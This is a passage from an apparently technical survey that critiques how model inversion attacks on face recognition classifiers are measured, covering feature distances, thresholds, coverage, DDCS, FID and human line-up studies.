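MIDRE's reconstructions are much further from the target than BiDO's when measured with FaceNet's features, but closer when measured with E's, and attack accuracy is also higher for MIDRE. The FaceNet gap of 0.42 is far larger than the standard deviations over three runs (0.02 and 0.03), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Because MIDRE erases parts of the training images, its reconstructions may contain enough of the target for a classifier trained on those people to identify, but still be far from a whole face of the target in FaceNet's feature space. People would have to look at the images to test that. On FaceScrub, Trap-MID's reconstructions were slightly closer to the target than the undefended model's when measured with FaceNet (0.74 against 0.78), but further away when measured with E (114 against 96). FaceNet distance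 and attack accuracy conflicted in a similar way for Smith and colleagues' adversarially trained models.

### Why distance and accuracy can part even within E

E can recognise the target in an image that is far from all the target's photographs, because many changes to the features don't affect its output. Inception-v3, a common choice for E, represents each image with 2,048 features. E's probabilities for 530 people depend only on the differences between 530 scores, and at most 529 independent directions in the feature space can affect those differences. Moving an image's features along any of the remaining 1,519 or more directions leaves E's output unchanged but still adds to the distance.

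Differences in style could move images in just that way. Chen and colleagues attacked a VGG16 classifier of CelebA faces with generators trained on three sets of public data:

| Public data | Attack | Attack accuracy | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Zhang and colleagues | 21% | 1,772.50 |
| CelebA | Chen and colleagues | 72% | 1,380.22 |
| FFHQ | Zhang and colleagues | 15% | 3,014.45 |
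| FFHQ | Chen and colleagues | 36% | 2,994.32 |
| FaceScrub | Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 3,003.90 |
| FaceScrub | Chen and colleagues | 13% | 2,997.52 |

In the last four rows, accuracy ranges from 3% to 36% while the distance stays within 1% of 3,000. Chen and colleagues' attack with FFHQ was also more accurate than the older attack with CelebA, 36% to 21%, but its distance was 69% greater. The framing or lighting of the other datasets may have moved every image far in directions that don't matter to the classifier, hiding the smaller differences that do. An unnoticed difference in how the researchers processed the images would produce the same pattern. Measuring the distance for some ordinary generated faces from each dataset would have shown how much of the 3,000 was present before the attack began.

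Comparisons between papers are even riskier. When Chen and colleagues repeated Zhang and colleagues' attack on face.evoLVe, accuracy fell but the distance improved, falling from 1,923.72 to 1,703.52. Averaging five images instead of keeping the best one could explain the lower accuracy, but it should have made the distance worse. The two papers must differ in something else, such as the trained weights of E or the handling of the images. Liu and colleagues reasonably limit comparisons of this distance to results from the same evaluation model.

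*Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) calculates the distance only for images that E recognises as the target, because attacks with low accuracy otherwise tend to have much higher distances. The distance then describes only the successful images, which can change how attacks rank. Suppose attack A succeeds with 20% of its images, at an average distance of 1,000, and attack B succeeds with 80%, at an average of 1,200, while the failures of both average 2,400. A has the lower average distance over successful images, but B has the lower average over all images, at 1,440 compared with 2,120.

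| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 2,120 | 1,440 |
| Hits only | 1,000 | 1,200 |

B is better over all images, but A is better among the hits. Both comparisons are correct, but a paper that reported only the second would make A look like the more dangerous attack. The filter also keeps any false positives from E, so the distance still depends on E's mistakes.

### The effect of more photographs, wrong labels and averaging

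Adding a private photograph can never increase the distance to the nearest one, and it will often reduce it. Suppose the distances from a reconstruction to the target's photographs are independent and spread evenly between 1 and 2. With n photographs, the expected minimum is

1 + 1/(n + 1)

That is 1.17 for five photographs, 1.04 for 27 and 1.02 for 64. In Struppek and colleagues' experiments, CelebA had about 27 training photographs per person and FaceScrub about 64. Equally good reconstructions would therefore tend to score slightly better on FaceScrub, for reasons unrelated to privacy. The effect is larger when a few people in one dataset have many more photographs than the others.

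FaceScrub's many wrong labels are a problem for the same reason. If even one photograph of a stranger is among the target's images, a reconstruction of that stranger can have a small distance. The centroid is much less sensitive to this, because one wrong photograph out of 64 contributes only 1/64 of the average.

Averaging over reconstructions can conceal the most serious leaks. If 49 of a person's 50 reconstructions have a distance of 1.20 and one has a distance of 0.10, the average is 1.18. That drop is smaller than the variation between runs in many experiments, yet the attack has produced an image that is almost indistinguishable from a private photograph in the feature space. Reporting the lowest distance for each person, or the share of images below some limit, would reveal it. Whether an attack reproduces one private photograph is a separate question from how many it covers.

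The average also depends on which images the attacker keeps. Against one FaceScrub classifier, the Plug & Play attack's 50 selected images per person had an average FaceNet distance of 0.720. With the same classifier and generator but without the final selection, which uses only T, the average was 0.820.

### Calibrating against real photographs

Interpreting these distances requires knowing how far apart real photographs of the same person are, and how far apart photographs of different people are. Struppek and colleagues report the average distance between photographs of the same person in FaceNet's features, which is 0.63 for FaceScrub and 0.66 for CelebA. The researchers take the closeness of their attack's results, such as 0.72, to these averages as further evidence of success.

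This comparison favours the attack, because it uses the reconstruction's distance to the nearest of dozens of photographs but a real photograph's average distance to all of them. A real photograph's distance to its own nearest neighbour would be lower than 0.63. Struppek and colleagues had a good reason to avoid minimum distances here. Both datasets contain mirror images and copies of the same photograph that differ only in resolution or cropping, and the distance between two copies would be close to zero. Removing the copies first would allow a fair comparison.

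The formula for the centroid gives another reason why reconstructions can appear closer to the target than real photographs do. An image at the centroid has an average squared distance of V from the person's photographs, while the average between two different photographs is 2nV/(n − 1), or about 2V when n is large. A bland, average version of the target can therefore be about half as far from the photographs, in squared distance, as they are from one another. Together with the use of the minimum, this may explain why attacks scored between 124 and 158 in E's features when real photographs scored 168. The lower scores do not mean that the reconstructions were better likenesses than photographs.

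A full calibration would treat real photographs exactly as it treats reconstructions:

1. Set aside photographs of each target that neither T nor E saw in training, and remove any copies of the private photographs.
2. Measure the distance from each of these held-out photographs to the nearest private photograph of the same person.
3. Do the same for photographs of other people, measuring their distance to the target's nearest private photograph.
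4. Choose a threshold that only a small, stated share of the other people pass, such as 1%.
5. Report the share of reconstructions that pass, next to the share of held-out photographs that do.

Readers can roughly interpret a 60% pass rate for reconstructions if they know that 90% of held-out photographs and 1% of strangers pass the same threshold. An average distance of 0.72 does not show how the reconstructions compare with either group.

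Face recognition systems already work this way. Schroff and colleagues define two rates for a threshold t:

Validation rate = share of same-person pairs with squared distance ≤ t

False accept rate = share of different-person pairs with squared distance ≤ t

Raising the distance threshold t increases both the false accept rate and the share of same-person pairs accepted. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, the best network tested accepted 89.4% of same-person pairs in a large test set, so even pairs of real photographs of one person were rejected about a tenth of the time.

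It is tempting to take a threshold from their paper. On a standard test of face pairs called Labeled Faces in the Wild, 1.242 separated same-person from different-person pairs with 99.63% accuracy, and by that standard most of the distances above would count as matches. But Schroff and colleagues chose it for their own network, which they trained on between 100 and 200 million face images. The public FaceNet that researchers use for model inversion has a different architecture and different training data. The threshold is also for comparing two photographs, whereas the nearest-neighbour distance gives each reconstruction dozens of chances to match. If a stranger has a 0.1% chance of matching any one photograph and the chances are independent, the chance of matching at least one of 64 is

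1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 6.2%

Photographs of the same person resemble each other, so the true rate would probably be lower, but it could still be well above 0.1%. Calibrating the minimum itself, as in step 3, avoids this problem.

### Thresholds in research on face templates

Researchers who study template inversion, a closely related attack, do use thresholds. Many face recognition systems store a template, which is a list of features, instead of a photograph. An attacker who has obtained a template tries to reconstruct the face it came from. The obvious test is whether the reconstruction would get past a recognition system.

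*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) distinguishes two versions of this test. A type-I attack compares the reconstruction with the photograph that produced the template, and a type-II attack compares it with a different photograph of the same person. These names are unrelated to Type I and Type II adversarial examples. The paper also reports results for the original photographs as a benchmark.

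The two versions can give very different results. The table shows one test from *Reconstruct Face from Features Using GAN Generator as a Distribution Constraint* (2022). The threshold is a similarity, so a higher value is stricter.

| False accept rate | Threshold | Real pairs accepted | Type-I success | Type-II success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4734 | 50.3% | 98.0% | 29.4% |
| 10% | 0.3780 | 92.7% | 100% | 76.1% |

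At the stricter threshold, a false accept rate of 0.1%, nearly every reconstruction matched its own source photograph, but only 29.4% matched another photograph of the same person. Real photographs of the same person matched each other only half the time. In another test in the same paper, at the same false accept rate, 9.1% of reconstructions matched another photograph of the same person, while real pairs matched 99.8% of the time. Compared with real pairs, the attack therefore did much worse in the second test than the two success rates alone suggest.

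For model inversion, the type-II test corresponds to comparing reconstructions with held-out photographs. If a reconstruction matched someone's private photographs but not their held-out ones, that would suggest the attack had recovered something particular to the training set, such as a pose or a pair of glasses, rather than a face that people could recognise elsewhere.

Whether a reconstruction counts as a match can depend on how strict the threshold is. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) estimates a threshold at which only one pair of strangers in a million would match. About 0.2% of reconstructions passed it in one setting, where errors built up at several stages of the attack. In an idealised setting with full access to the system and a perfect inversion step, more than 97% passed. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) uses a looser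 threshold, at which one pair in a thousand would match, and also tests whether the images are accepted by a recognition system other than the one that supplied the template. Success rates were lower on the other system for every method compared, which is further evidence that some of the match reflects one network's features rather than the face.

*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) builds this precaution into its definition of success. A reconstruction x̂ of a target photograph x succeeds if

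cosine similarity of f(x̂) and f(x) ≥ τ

where f must be a different network from the one under attack. It uses two such networks, ArcFace and AdaFace, averages their verdicts, and reports a 95% confidence interval. The thresholds τ are 0.1051 and 0.1111, set where each network wrongly accepts strangers about as often as it wrongly rejects genuine pairs. For unit-length features, a cosine similarity of 0.1051 is a squared distance of 1.79, which Schroff and colleagues' network would treat as two different people. A threshold thus belongs to the network and the data that produced it, and nobody should carry it over to another.

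Even with a carefully calibrated threshold, the false-match rate may not hold for an attack. It is measured on strangers who weren't selected to fool a network, while an attack searches for images that a network accepts. If FaceNet makes some of the same mistakes as T, wrong faces produced by the attack could pass much more often than 1% of the time. Researchers could estimate how often by asking people to pick out failed reconstructions and then measuring how many pass. They could also include generated faces of random people among the strangers in step 3, to check that matches don't simply reflect the style of generated images.

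### Following the distance during an attack

Researchers normally measure the distance once, at the end. Zhang, Lan and colleagues measured it at every step of the search, which helps to explain why an attack ends far from its target. At step t they recorded

p_t = the probability that T gives to the target class

d_t = the distance to the nearest private photograph of the target

g_t = the length of the gradient that guides the next step

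The attacker can see p_t and g_t but not d_t, since calculating it requires the private photographs.

Against an undefended classifier, p_t rose gradually while d_t fell steadily, so T's growing confidence reflected real progress. Against defended classifiers, p_t approached its maximum much earlier and d_t hardly fell. Because T was already almost certain, the gradient shrank and gave the search little guidance. Zhang, Lan and colleagues call this premature saturation. A map of T's confidence across part of the generator's latent space shows the cause. The undefended classifier was confident only in a small region around the target, while the defended ones were also confident across broad regions that contained other people's faces.

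The three defences they studied in this way, BiDO, MIDRE and NegLS, all made T more confident about strangers, meaning people outside the private data. On photographs of strangers, the average probability of T's top prediction was 0.42 with no defence, 0.60 with BiDO, 0.88 with MIDRE and 0.90 with NegLS. They then trained eight versions of each defence with different settings. Within each defence, versions that were more confident about strangers tended to have lower attack accuracy, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96.

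To test whether the confidence itself hinders the attack, they divided T's class scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature makes T less confident but does not change which class it ranks first or anything it has learned. When they raised the temperature of a defended model from 4 to 35, the average probability for strangers fell from 0.90 to 0.37 and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. Making an undefended model more confident lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

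This is strong evidence that much of the resistance came from misdirecting the search. The information about the targets was still in the model, and an attacker with white-box access could change the temperature as easily as the researchers did. A large final distance, like a low attack accuracy, therefore does not prove that T has not learned a person's face. The result also fits Smith and colleagues' finding that a modified attack recovered far more from NegLS.

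Overconfidence is only part of the explanation, though. At a temperature of 35, the defended model was slightly less confident about strangers than the undefended one, but attack accuracy was still lower, at 84% instead of 90%. TL-DMI and Trap-MID resisted the attack without large increases in confidence on FaceScrub. MixUp lowered that confidence from 0.42 to 0.27 and cut attack accuracy from 85.9% to 10.9%. With MixUp, reconstructions also stayed further from the target, and gradients during the search were smaller.

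The temperature experiment reports attack accuracy, not distance, so it does not show directly that the extra hits were closer to the private photographs. Recording d_t at each temperature would test this, especially in FaceNet's features and with held-out photographs for reference. If d_t fell into the range of those photographs but E still rejected the image, E would be the likelier source of the low score, and the next step would be to inspect the face visually. If T assigned the image high confidence while d_t stayed in the range of strangers, the search would have found the wrong person.

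## Whether a reconstruction shows a person or a particular training photograph

A reconstruction may be close to a private photograph because the attack recovered details of that photograph, or only because both images show the same person. Class-level recovery means learning the appearance of a class, such as Bob's face. Record-level recovery means reproducing a particular training example, such as a photograph of Bob squinting on a beach, with its pose, clothes and background.

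The standard attack searches for any image that the target model, T, assigns to Bob. Its objective has no term for a particular photograph, so any convincing portrait of him satisfies it. Researchers still disagree about how to classify such attacks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists Fredrikson and colleagues' pixel search as an attack on individual records. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) argues that the same attack recovers only the features of a class.

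### The objection that inversion recovers only a class

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* contrasts it with model inversion, which it describes as producing an average of the features that characterise a class. In face recognition, the average is recognisable because every photograph in a class shows the same person. If a class contains many different people or objects, the average may look like none of them.

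To illustrate this, the researchers ran a pixel search on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are types of objects and animals. None of the ten resulting images showed anything recognisable. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because pixel search also fails on deep face classifiers. Chen and colleagues later attacked a classifier of five CIFAR-10 classes using a generative prior and reached 96% attack accuracy, so attacks on varied classes can produce images that a second classifier recognises. But a recognisable image of a truck may not show a truck from the training set, so this result doesn't answer the main objection.

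The objection also applies to the original attack, which targeted the warfarin model. It inferred genetic markers with only 4% higher accuracy for patients in the training data than for patients outside it. The link between genes and dosage holds for everyone, so refusing to take part in the study would have done little to protect a patient.

*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) counts an attack as a privacy violation only if the attacker learns more about the training inputs than about other members of their classes. Its example is a classifier that separates men from women. An attack on the class "female" produces a generic woman's face, which does not reveal whether the training data included any particular woman.

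For face recognition, the result depends on whether the criterion protects photographs or people. If the model's owner leaves out one of Bob's many photographs, T still learns his face, so a portrait of him reveals little about that photograph. If the owner leaves out all of them, T has no class for Bob, so the attacker has nothing to target. Bob's exposure depends on whether he is in the data, whereas the warfarin patients' exposure did not.

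The distinction disappears when a class has only one training example, an exception that *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) also makes. Between that extreme and a large class, the model may depend on individual photographs to some degree. *SoK* measured this with a memorisation score:

memorisation of x = P(T labels x correctly, if trained with x) − P(T labels x correctly, if trained without x)

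The average score was 1.000 for a classifier trained on one photograph of each of 1,000 people, and 0.301 for one trained on 20 photographs of each. Even with 20 photographs per person, the model's outputs depended noticeably on individual photographs. An attack's failure to recover individual photographs may therefore be partly due to a weakness in the attack.

Class-level recovery can also expose incidental details of the photographs. In another experiment, *SoK* added a black square to the corner of some training images as a backdoor, a mark that triggers a chosen label. DeepInversion, an attack that uses no outside images, clearly reproduced the square, so the information must have come from the model. Similarly, if the same office appeared behind Bob in every photograph, T might learn the office as a feature of his class, and an attack might reveal it.

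Some attacks aim at individual records. Like the attacks mentioned earlier, *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) solves for training images from the trained weights, but its theory covers only certain two-class networks. *SoK* tested this method and nine others, and none reproduced the training set exactly.

### When a likeness is already harmful

Whether class-level recovery is harmful depends on what the classes are.

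| Classifier | What a typical image of the class reveals | What a particular record could add |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | One person's face | Clothes, companions and surroundings |
| Men and women | A generic man's or woman's face | The face of someone in the training data |
| Chest conditions | The usual signs of a condition | One patient's scan |
| Dog breeds | What the breed looks like | One dog and perhaps its owner's home |

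In face recognition, a recognisable portrait can be a serious leak even if it matches no private photograph. It may reveal what an unknown person looks like or, if the face is already public, that the person is enrolled in the system. For a clinic's patients or a security agency's staff, enrolment may be more sensitive than appearance.

For a disease classifier, a typical image contains little that isn't in a textbook, so a privacy claim needs evidence that the attack recovered something about a particular patient. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, and also maintain that record-level recovery is the far greater threat in face recognition too. A varied set of reconstructions could add to the harm by showing someone's usual hairstyles, accessories and expressions, but if the person's identity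 was the secret, the first recognisable portrait probably causes most of it.

Papers sometimes make claims that don match what they measured. Smith and colleagues, for example, report the rates at which models "leak training images", but attack accuracy measures how often the evaluation classifier, E, identifies the intended person. Their results support the claim that attacks can recover identities, but different measures would be needed to show that they recover particular training photographs.

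### One good likeness, repeated

An attack can score well on both attack accuracy and average nearest-neighbour distance while recovering very few photographs. Suppose T was trained on 20 photographs of each of 100 people, and two attacks each produce 20 images per person. Attack A makes one good portrait of each person and repeats it 20 times. Attack B makes 20 different portraits of each person, each closest to a different photograph. Every image from both attacks is 0.3 from its nearest private photograph, and E classifies every image as the intended person.

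| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Average nearest-neighbour distance | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Private photographs matched | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 2,000 of 2,000 (100%) |

Both attacks expose what all 100 people look like, but only B's reconstructions come close to the full set of photographs. Neither of the usual measures shows this difference, because both average over reconstructions, so an attack can repeat its best image without lowering either score.

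Li and colleagues confirmed this by using real training photographs as if they were reconstructions, so every image was a perfect match. They took a fixed number from each person, and attack accuracy stayed close to 100% whether that number was small or large.

Real attacks do produce reconstructions that are nearly identical to each other. Li and colleagues show several from the Plug & Play attack and attribute the similarity to the attack optimising each image separately, so that different searches often end at nearly the same face.

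### Coverage

*SoK* measures variety by finding which private images the reconstructions match. Let R be the set of reconstructions, D the private dataset and m(r) the private image closest to reconstruction r, chosen from the same class. Then

average minimal distance = (1/|R|) · Σ_r d(r, m(r))

coverage = (number of different private images among all the m(r)) / |D|

The distance d compares pixels using the average squared difference (MSE), or the PSNR or SSIM measures described earlier. The average minimal distance is the nearest-neighbour distance calculated on pixels instead of features. Coverage is 5% for attack A and 100% for attack B.

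As described earlier, R must be the same size as D and must be selected without using the private data. The size matters because adding images can raise coverage considerably while hardly changing their quality, as researchers found when they scored between 5,000 and 40,000 DeepInversion reconstructions for a private dataset of 20,000 images.

They then tested how coverage depends on training set size, using VGG16 classifiers of the same 1,000 people from CelebA. The table gives coverage by MSE for two generative attacks, along with the lowest coverage possible if an attack produces at least one image of each person.

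| Training images | Photographs per person | Lowest possible | Yuan and colleagues' attack | Zhang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 50% | 56.1% | 60.9% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 20% | 31.6% | 43.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 20.6% | 37.2% |
| 15,000 | 15 | 6.7% | 16.4% | 33.7% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 5% | 13.5% | 32.2% |

The first row shows 100% because each person has only one photograph, so any image produced for that person counts as a match, however poor the likeness.

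*SoK* takes the decline as a sign that attacks recover general information about the training data and not the details of individual images. Part of it is simple arithmetic, though. For Yuan and colleagues' attack, the number of different photographs matched per person rose from 1 to about 2.7 while the number available rose from 1 to 20. The last row is still good evidence that the attack's images lack variety. If its 20 images of each person had each matched one of the 20 photographs at random, the expected coverage would have been

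1 − (1 − 1/20)²⁰ ≈ 64%

Coverage can also be high when the images show nothing. Fredrikson and colleagues' pixel search produces images resembling noise on deep networks, yet with 20,000 training images and SSIM as the measure, it covered 54.8% of the photographs, compared with 18.5% for Yuan and colleagues' attack. Every reconstruction has a nearest photograph, however distant, and the matches for noise may be spread almost at random. The pixel search's matches were much less similar on average, scoring 0.023 compared with 0.161 for Yuan and colleagues' attack, where 1 means identical. Coverage is therefore informative only when reported with the distance or when matches beyond a set distance are excluded.

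If the private data contains two almost identical copies of a photograph, one perfect reconstruction matches only one of them, and the other counts as unrecovered. Researchers should remove the extra copies before calculating coverage.

### The Diversity and Distance Composite Score

The Diversity and Distance Composite Score (DDCS) of Li and colleagues combines closeness and coverage in one number. It uses the same pairing of reconstructions with photographs but averages over the private photographs, so repeating a good image does not raise the score.

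1. For each reconstruction, find the closest photograph in the private dataset.
2. Record the distance between them in a list belonging to that photograph.
3. Summarise each photograph's list by its average distance or its smallest distance. Call the result s.
4. Give the photograph a score of 1/(s + c), where c is a constant that stops the score from becoming enormous when s is close to zero. A photograph with an empty list scores 0.
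5. Add up the scores and divide by the number of private photographs.

Using the average in step 3 gives DDCS-avg, and using the smallest distance gives DDCS-best. The distance is LPIPS, the patch-based measure mentioned earlier. With c = 1, a photograph matched at a distance of 0.3 scores 1/1.3, or about 0.77. If the distances in the earlier example were LPIPS distances, attack B would score 0.77 and attack A about 0.04.

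Adding a poorer match for a photograph lowers DDCS-avg but does not change DDCS-best. For example, if an attack matches a photograph at a distance of 0.2 and then at 0.6, the average distance rises to 0.4 and DDCS-avg falls. DDCS-best is therefore better for measuring how much an attack could expose, and DDCS-avg for describing its typical output.

Li and colleagues tested the score on classifiers trained to recognise 1,000 people from 50,981 images in UMDFaces, a collection of face photographs. They compared the Plug & Play attack with two variants that retrain its generator using T. The first, HLoss, uses a training term from Chen and colleagues that favours images T classifies confidently. This term creates visible artefacts with StyleGAN2, so the second, Li and colleagues' own, restricts the generator's updates to keep the images realistic, then pools the results with those from an ordinary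 generator.

The coverage column uses a different definition from *SoK*. Here, a private photograph counts as covered only if a reconstruction falls within a limited neighbourhood around it in the feature space of a public Inception network.

| Target model | Attack | Attack accuracy | Coverage | DDCS-avg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | HLoss | 49.6% | 16.0% | 0.416 |
| VGG16 | Plug & Play | 97.7% | 32.1% | 0.505 |
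| VGG16 | Li and colleagues | 97.7% | 39.1% | 0.677 |
| AlexNet | HLoss | 16.7% | 15.4% | 0.390 |
| AlexNet | Plug & Play | 54.0% | 29.8% | 0.460 |
| AlexNet | Li and colleagues | 54.0% | 37.0% | 0.619 |

Against VGG16, E classified nearly all of the Plug & Play attack's images as the intended person, but these images covered less than a third of the private photographs. The new variant raised coverage to 39% without changing the accuracy. In the DDCS matching, most private photographs had no match, and the unmatched ones tended to be more complex. Against dog-breed classifiers, the Plug & Play attack's coverage was only 4% to 7%, depending on the target model.

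DDCS also rises when an attack produces more images. The new variant pools the output of two generators, so its gain reflects a better attack only if the pool contains no more images than the Plug & Play attack's set.

General resemblance also seems to raise the score substantially. Against AlexNet, E identified the intended person in less than a third as many images from HLoss as from the Plug & Play attack, yet HLoss's DDCS was 85% as high. Any realistic face has a nearest neighbour among 50,981 photographs, and the matching in step 1 ignores which person the attack was targeting. Scoring the same number of faces generated without T would show how much of the 0.46 comes from general resemblance.

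Li and colleagues suggest that model owners could use the matches to find vulnerable photographs, then alter or remove them. But a bland, front-facing photograph may be the closest match for any average portrait of that person, whether or not T trained on it. Retraining T without the matched photograph and repeating the attack would test this directly. If the new reconstructions were just as close to the omitted photograph, the match would reflect the person's general appearance. If they were further away, that would suggest record-level leakage.

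The constant c affects how the score weighs closeness against variety. With c = 0.01, one exact match contributes 100, as much as 50 matches at a distance of 0.49 contribute together. With c = 1, the exact match contributes 1 and the 50 matches contribute about 34. Scores calculated with different values of c are not comparable, so papers need to report the value they used.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

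The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) reflects both variety and realism, and it needs no pairing of reconstructions with photographs. A public Inception network turns each image into a list of features. FID then summarises the private images by the mean μ_p and covariance Σ_p of their features, and the reconstructions by μ_r and Σ_r:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_p‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_p − 2(Σ_r Σ_p)^(1/2))

Here, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the private images and the reconstructions both have a mean of 0, but their standard deviations are 3 and 1, the FID is 4. Lower values are better, so this attack scores worse because its images are too alike.

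FID cannot show whether a reconstruction depicts the right person. If an attack produced perfect portraits of Alice and Bob but swapped their names, the FID would stay the same because the set of images would not change. Repeated images can also raise the FID. In an example from Li and colleagues, two attacks recover the same four photographs, but the one that also outputs duplicates has an FID of 27.52, compared with 18.29 for the other.

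FID can also conflict with visual inspection. In the CelebA tests of *SoK*, DeepInversion had a better FID than Inv-Alignment (235 against 358), although Inv-Alignment's images were clearly faces and some of DeepInversion's were hard to interpret. *Rethinking Model Inversion Attacks With Patch-Wise Reconstruction* (2023) reports that the VMI attack beat the paper's own method on FID because VMI's images were more varied, even though the classifier was less confident that they belonged to the target class. The paper recommends measuring precision, coverage and density instead. The researchers had an interest in that conclusion, but their explanation is plausible.

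### Calculating FID only for accepted images

Chen and colleagues calculated FID only for images that E accepted, because they wanted to know how much further detail an attack reveals once it has the right identity. Yuan and colleagues applied the same restriction, and Liu and Chen kept it for consistency with earlier work. Qiu and colleagues used all the reconstructions, so a FID from their benchmark does not measure the same thing.

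The restriction can make the stronger of two attacks look worse. Suppose attack B produces every successful image that attack A does, and also produces crude but recognisable portraits in some cases where A fails. B exposes more people, but its FID may be worse because the calculation includes the crude portraits.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues may show this effect. They attacked a VGG16 classifier alone, then together with two other classifiers trained on the same private data.

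| | VGG16 alone | Three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy | 72% | 95% |
| Nearest-neighbour feature distance | 1,380 | 1,217 |
| FID of accepted images | 23.72 | 30.22 |

The joint attack did better on accuracy and distance but worse on FID. Its images may have been less realistic or less varied, or its additional successes may have been harder cases that the first attack's FID left out. Computing FID on all the images would help distinguish these explanations.

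The restricted FID also depends on how many images E accepts. FID tends to be higher with fewer images because the covariance estimate is less reliable. If two attacks each produce 5,000 images and E accepts 21% of one set and 72% of the other, the restricted FID uses 1,050 images for the first attack and 3,600 for the second. The restriction therefore helps a weak attack by discarding its failures but hurts it by leaving a smaller sample. The problem is worst against a strong defence, when E may accept only a few per cent of the images.

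A fairer comparison would report FID for all the reconstructions, then for equal-sized random samples of the accepted ones. Calculating FID for the same number of held-out private photographs would show how low it could realistically go. The accepted samples would still include E's false positives.

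## Visual inspection by people

The main worry about model inversion attacks on face recognition models is that somebody could recognise the person in a reconstruction. Showing reconstructions to people tests this directly. Attack accuracy and feature distance only predict what people would see, and they depend on how another network represents faces.

Looking at the images also reveals failures that automatic scores miss. Ho and colleagues print reconstructions next to private photographs of the intended people. The evaluation classifier, E, gave each reconstruction a probability of at least 91% for the target, although the faces belong to other people. Viewers would be even quicker to reject the noise-like images that another classifier accepted.

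People can also miss a leak that software detects. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) compares four ways of rebuilding faces from stored templates. Eigenfaces, an old statistical method, produced worse-looking images than some of the neural networks, but recognition software matched its images to the right person most often. An attacker with access to a face search engine may therefore identify someone from a picture that people would not recognise.

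### Example images and controlled studies

Papers on model inversion usually include a figure with private photographs beside their reconstructions. The figure can show that an attack sometimes works, or that E is sometimes wrong, but not how often either happens. If an attack produces 5,000 images and only 1% of them resemble the target, the researchers still have 50 good images to choose from for the figure.

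The problem is greatest when the examples are the only evidence. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) attacked models that take images and text as input and answer in text. For two publicly released models, the paper shows reconstructions of celebrities beside training photographs but gives no success rate, so readers cannot tell how many attempts failed.

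A controlled study takes the choice of images away from the researchers and makes the answers easier to interpret. It needs four things:

- Researchers draw the images at random from everything the attack outputs, after any selection that a real attacker could make.
- Raters do not know which attack produced an image or which answer the researchers hope for.
- Some trials are real non-matches, in which the photographs show somebody other than the target. These reveal how often raters see a likeness that isn't there.
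- Raters can answer that the target is not present. Otherwise they have to choose a face even when none looks right.

### Picking the target out of a line-up

The first study of attacks on face classifiers met several of these conditions. Fredrikson and colleagues attacked all 40 people in their dataset and recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction with five photographs and either picked the matching person or answered that none matched. The target was among the five in 80% of trials. In 10% of trials, a real photograph replaced the reconstruction to measure how well workers could match faces. The researchers ran every batch three times with the same images.

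Identified accuracy is the share of correct answers in trials where the target was present, excluded accuracy is the share in trials where the target was absent, and overall accuracy is the share across all trials. A worker who always answers "not present" gets 100% excluded accuracy and 0% identified accuracy, while one who always picks a face gets 0% excluded accuracy.

| Target model | Overall | Identified | Excluded |
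|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (no hidden layers) | 75% | up to 87% | at least about 27% |
| Multilayer perceptron (one hidden layer) | lower | charted only | charted only |
| Denoising autoencoder (two hidden layers) | lower | charted only | charted only |

Fredrikson and colleagues give exact figures only for softmax regression, and the 27% is an inference from them. If the target was present in 80% of the trials, then

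0.75 = 0.8 · identified + 0.2 · excluded

With identified accuracy at 87% or less, excluded accuracy must be at least 27%. It could be much higher, so the published numbers don't show how often workers matched a reconstruction to a stranger. The researchers say workers did at least twice as well as random guessing among the six answers for all three models. The softmax average is above 80% in the paper's introduction but 75% in its results.

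The paper also reports nearly 95% accuracy for "skilled workers", defined as those who completed at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy. This figure is partly circular because the researchers selected these workers for their accuracy on the same tasks. Testing workers beforehand on separate pairs of real photographs would avoid this.

The difficulty of a line-up also depends on the wrong options. Fredrikson and colleagues chose theirs at random, so a worker could often have found the target from sex, hair or glasses alone. *LBFTI* (2026), which presents an attack on face templates, also uses three random wrong options. Participants match each reconstruction to one of four photographs and cannot answer "none", so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The questionnaire does include questions with obvious answers to filter out careless participants.

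*Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* describes a harder test. For each reconstruction, 200 participants saw the five photographs that recognition software rated most similar, and said which, if any, showed the same person. With Eigenfaces, participants found a match about 50% of the time. The paper compares this with 20% for random guessing, but participants could select more than one photograph, which would raise the chance level.

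Small studies give only rough estimates even when the task is realistic. *DiffMI* (2025) combined a same-person question with a line-up, but it had only ten participants. Several complained that two candidates looked too similar.

### Comparing human answers with automatic measures

Researchers can also check automatic measures against human judgements. Sun and colleagues, whose study of gradient attacks appears near the start of this report, did this on five datasets, with 14 classifiers for each.

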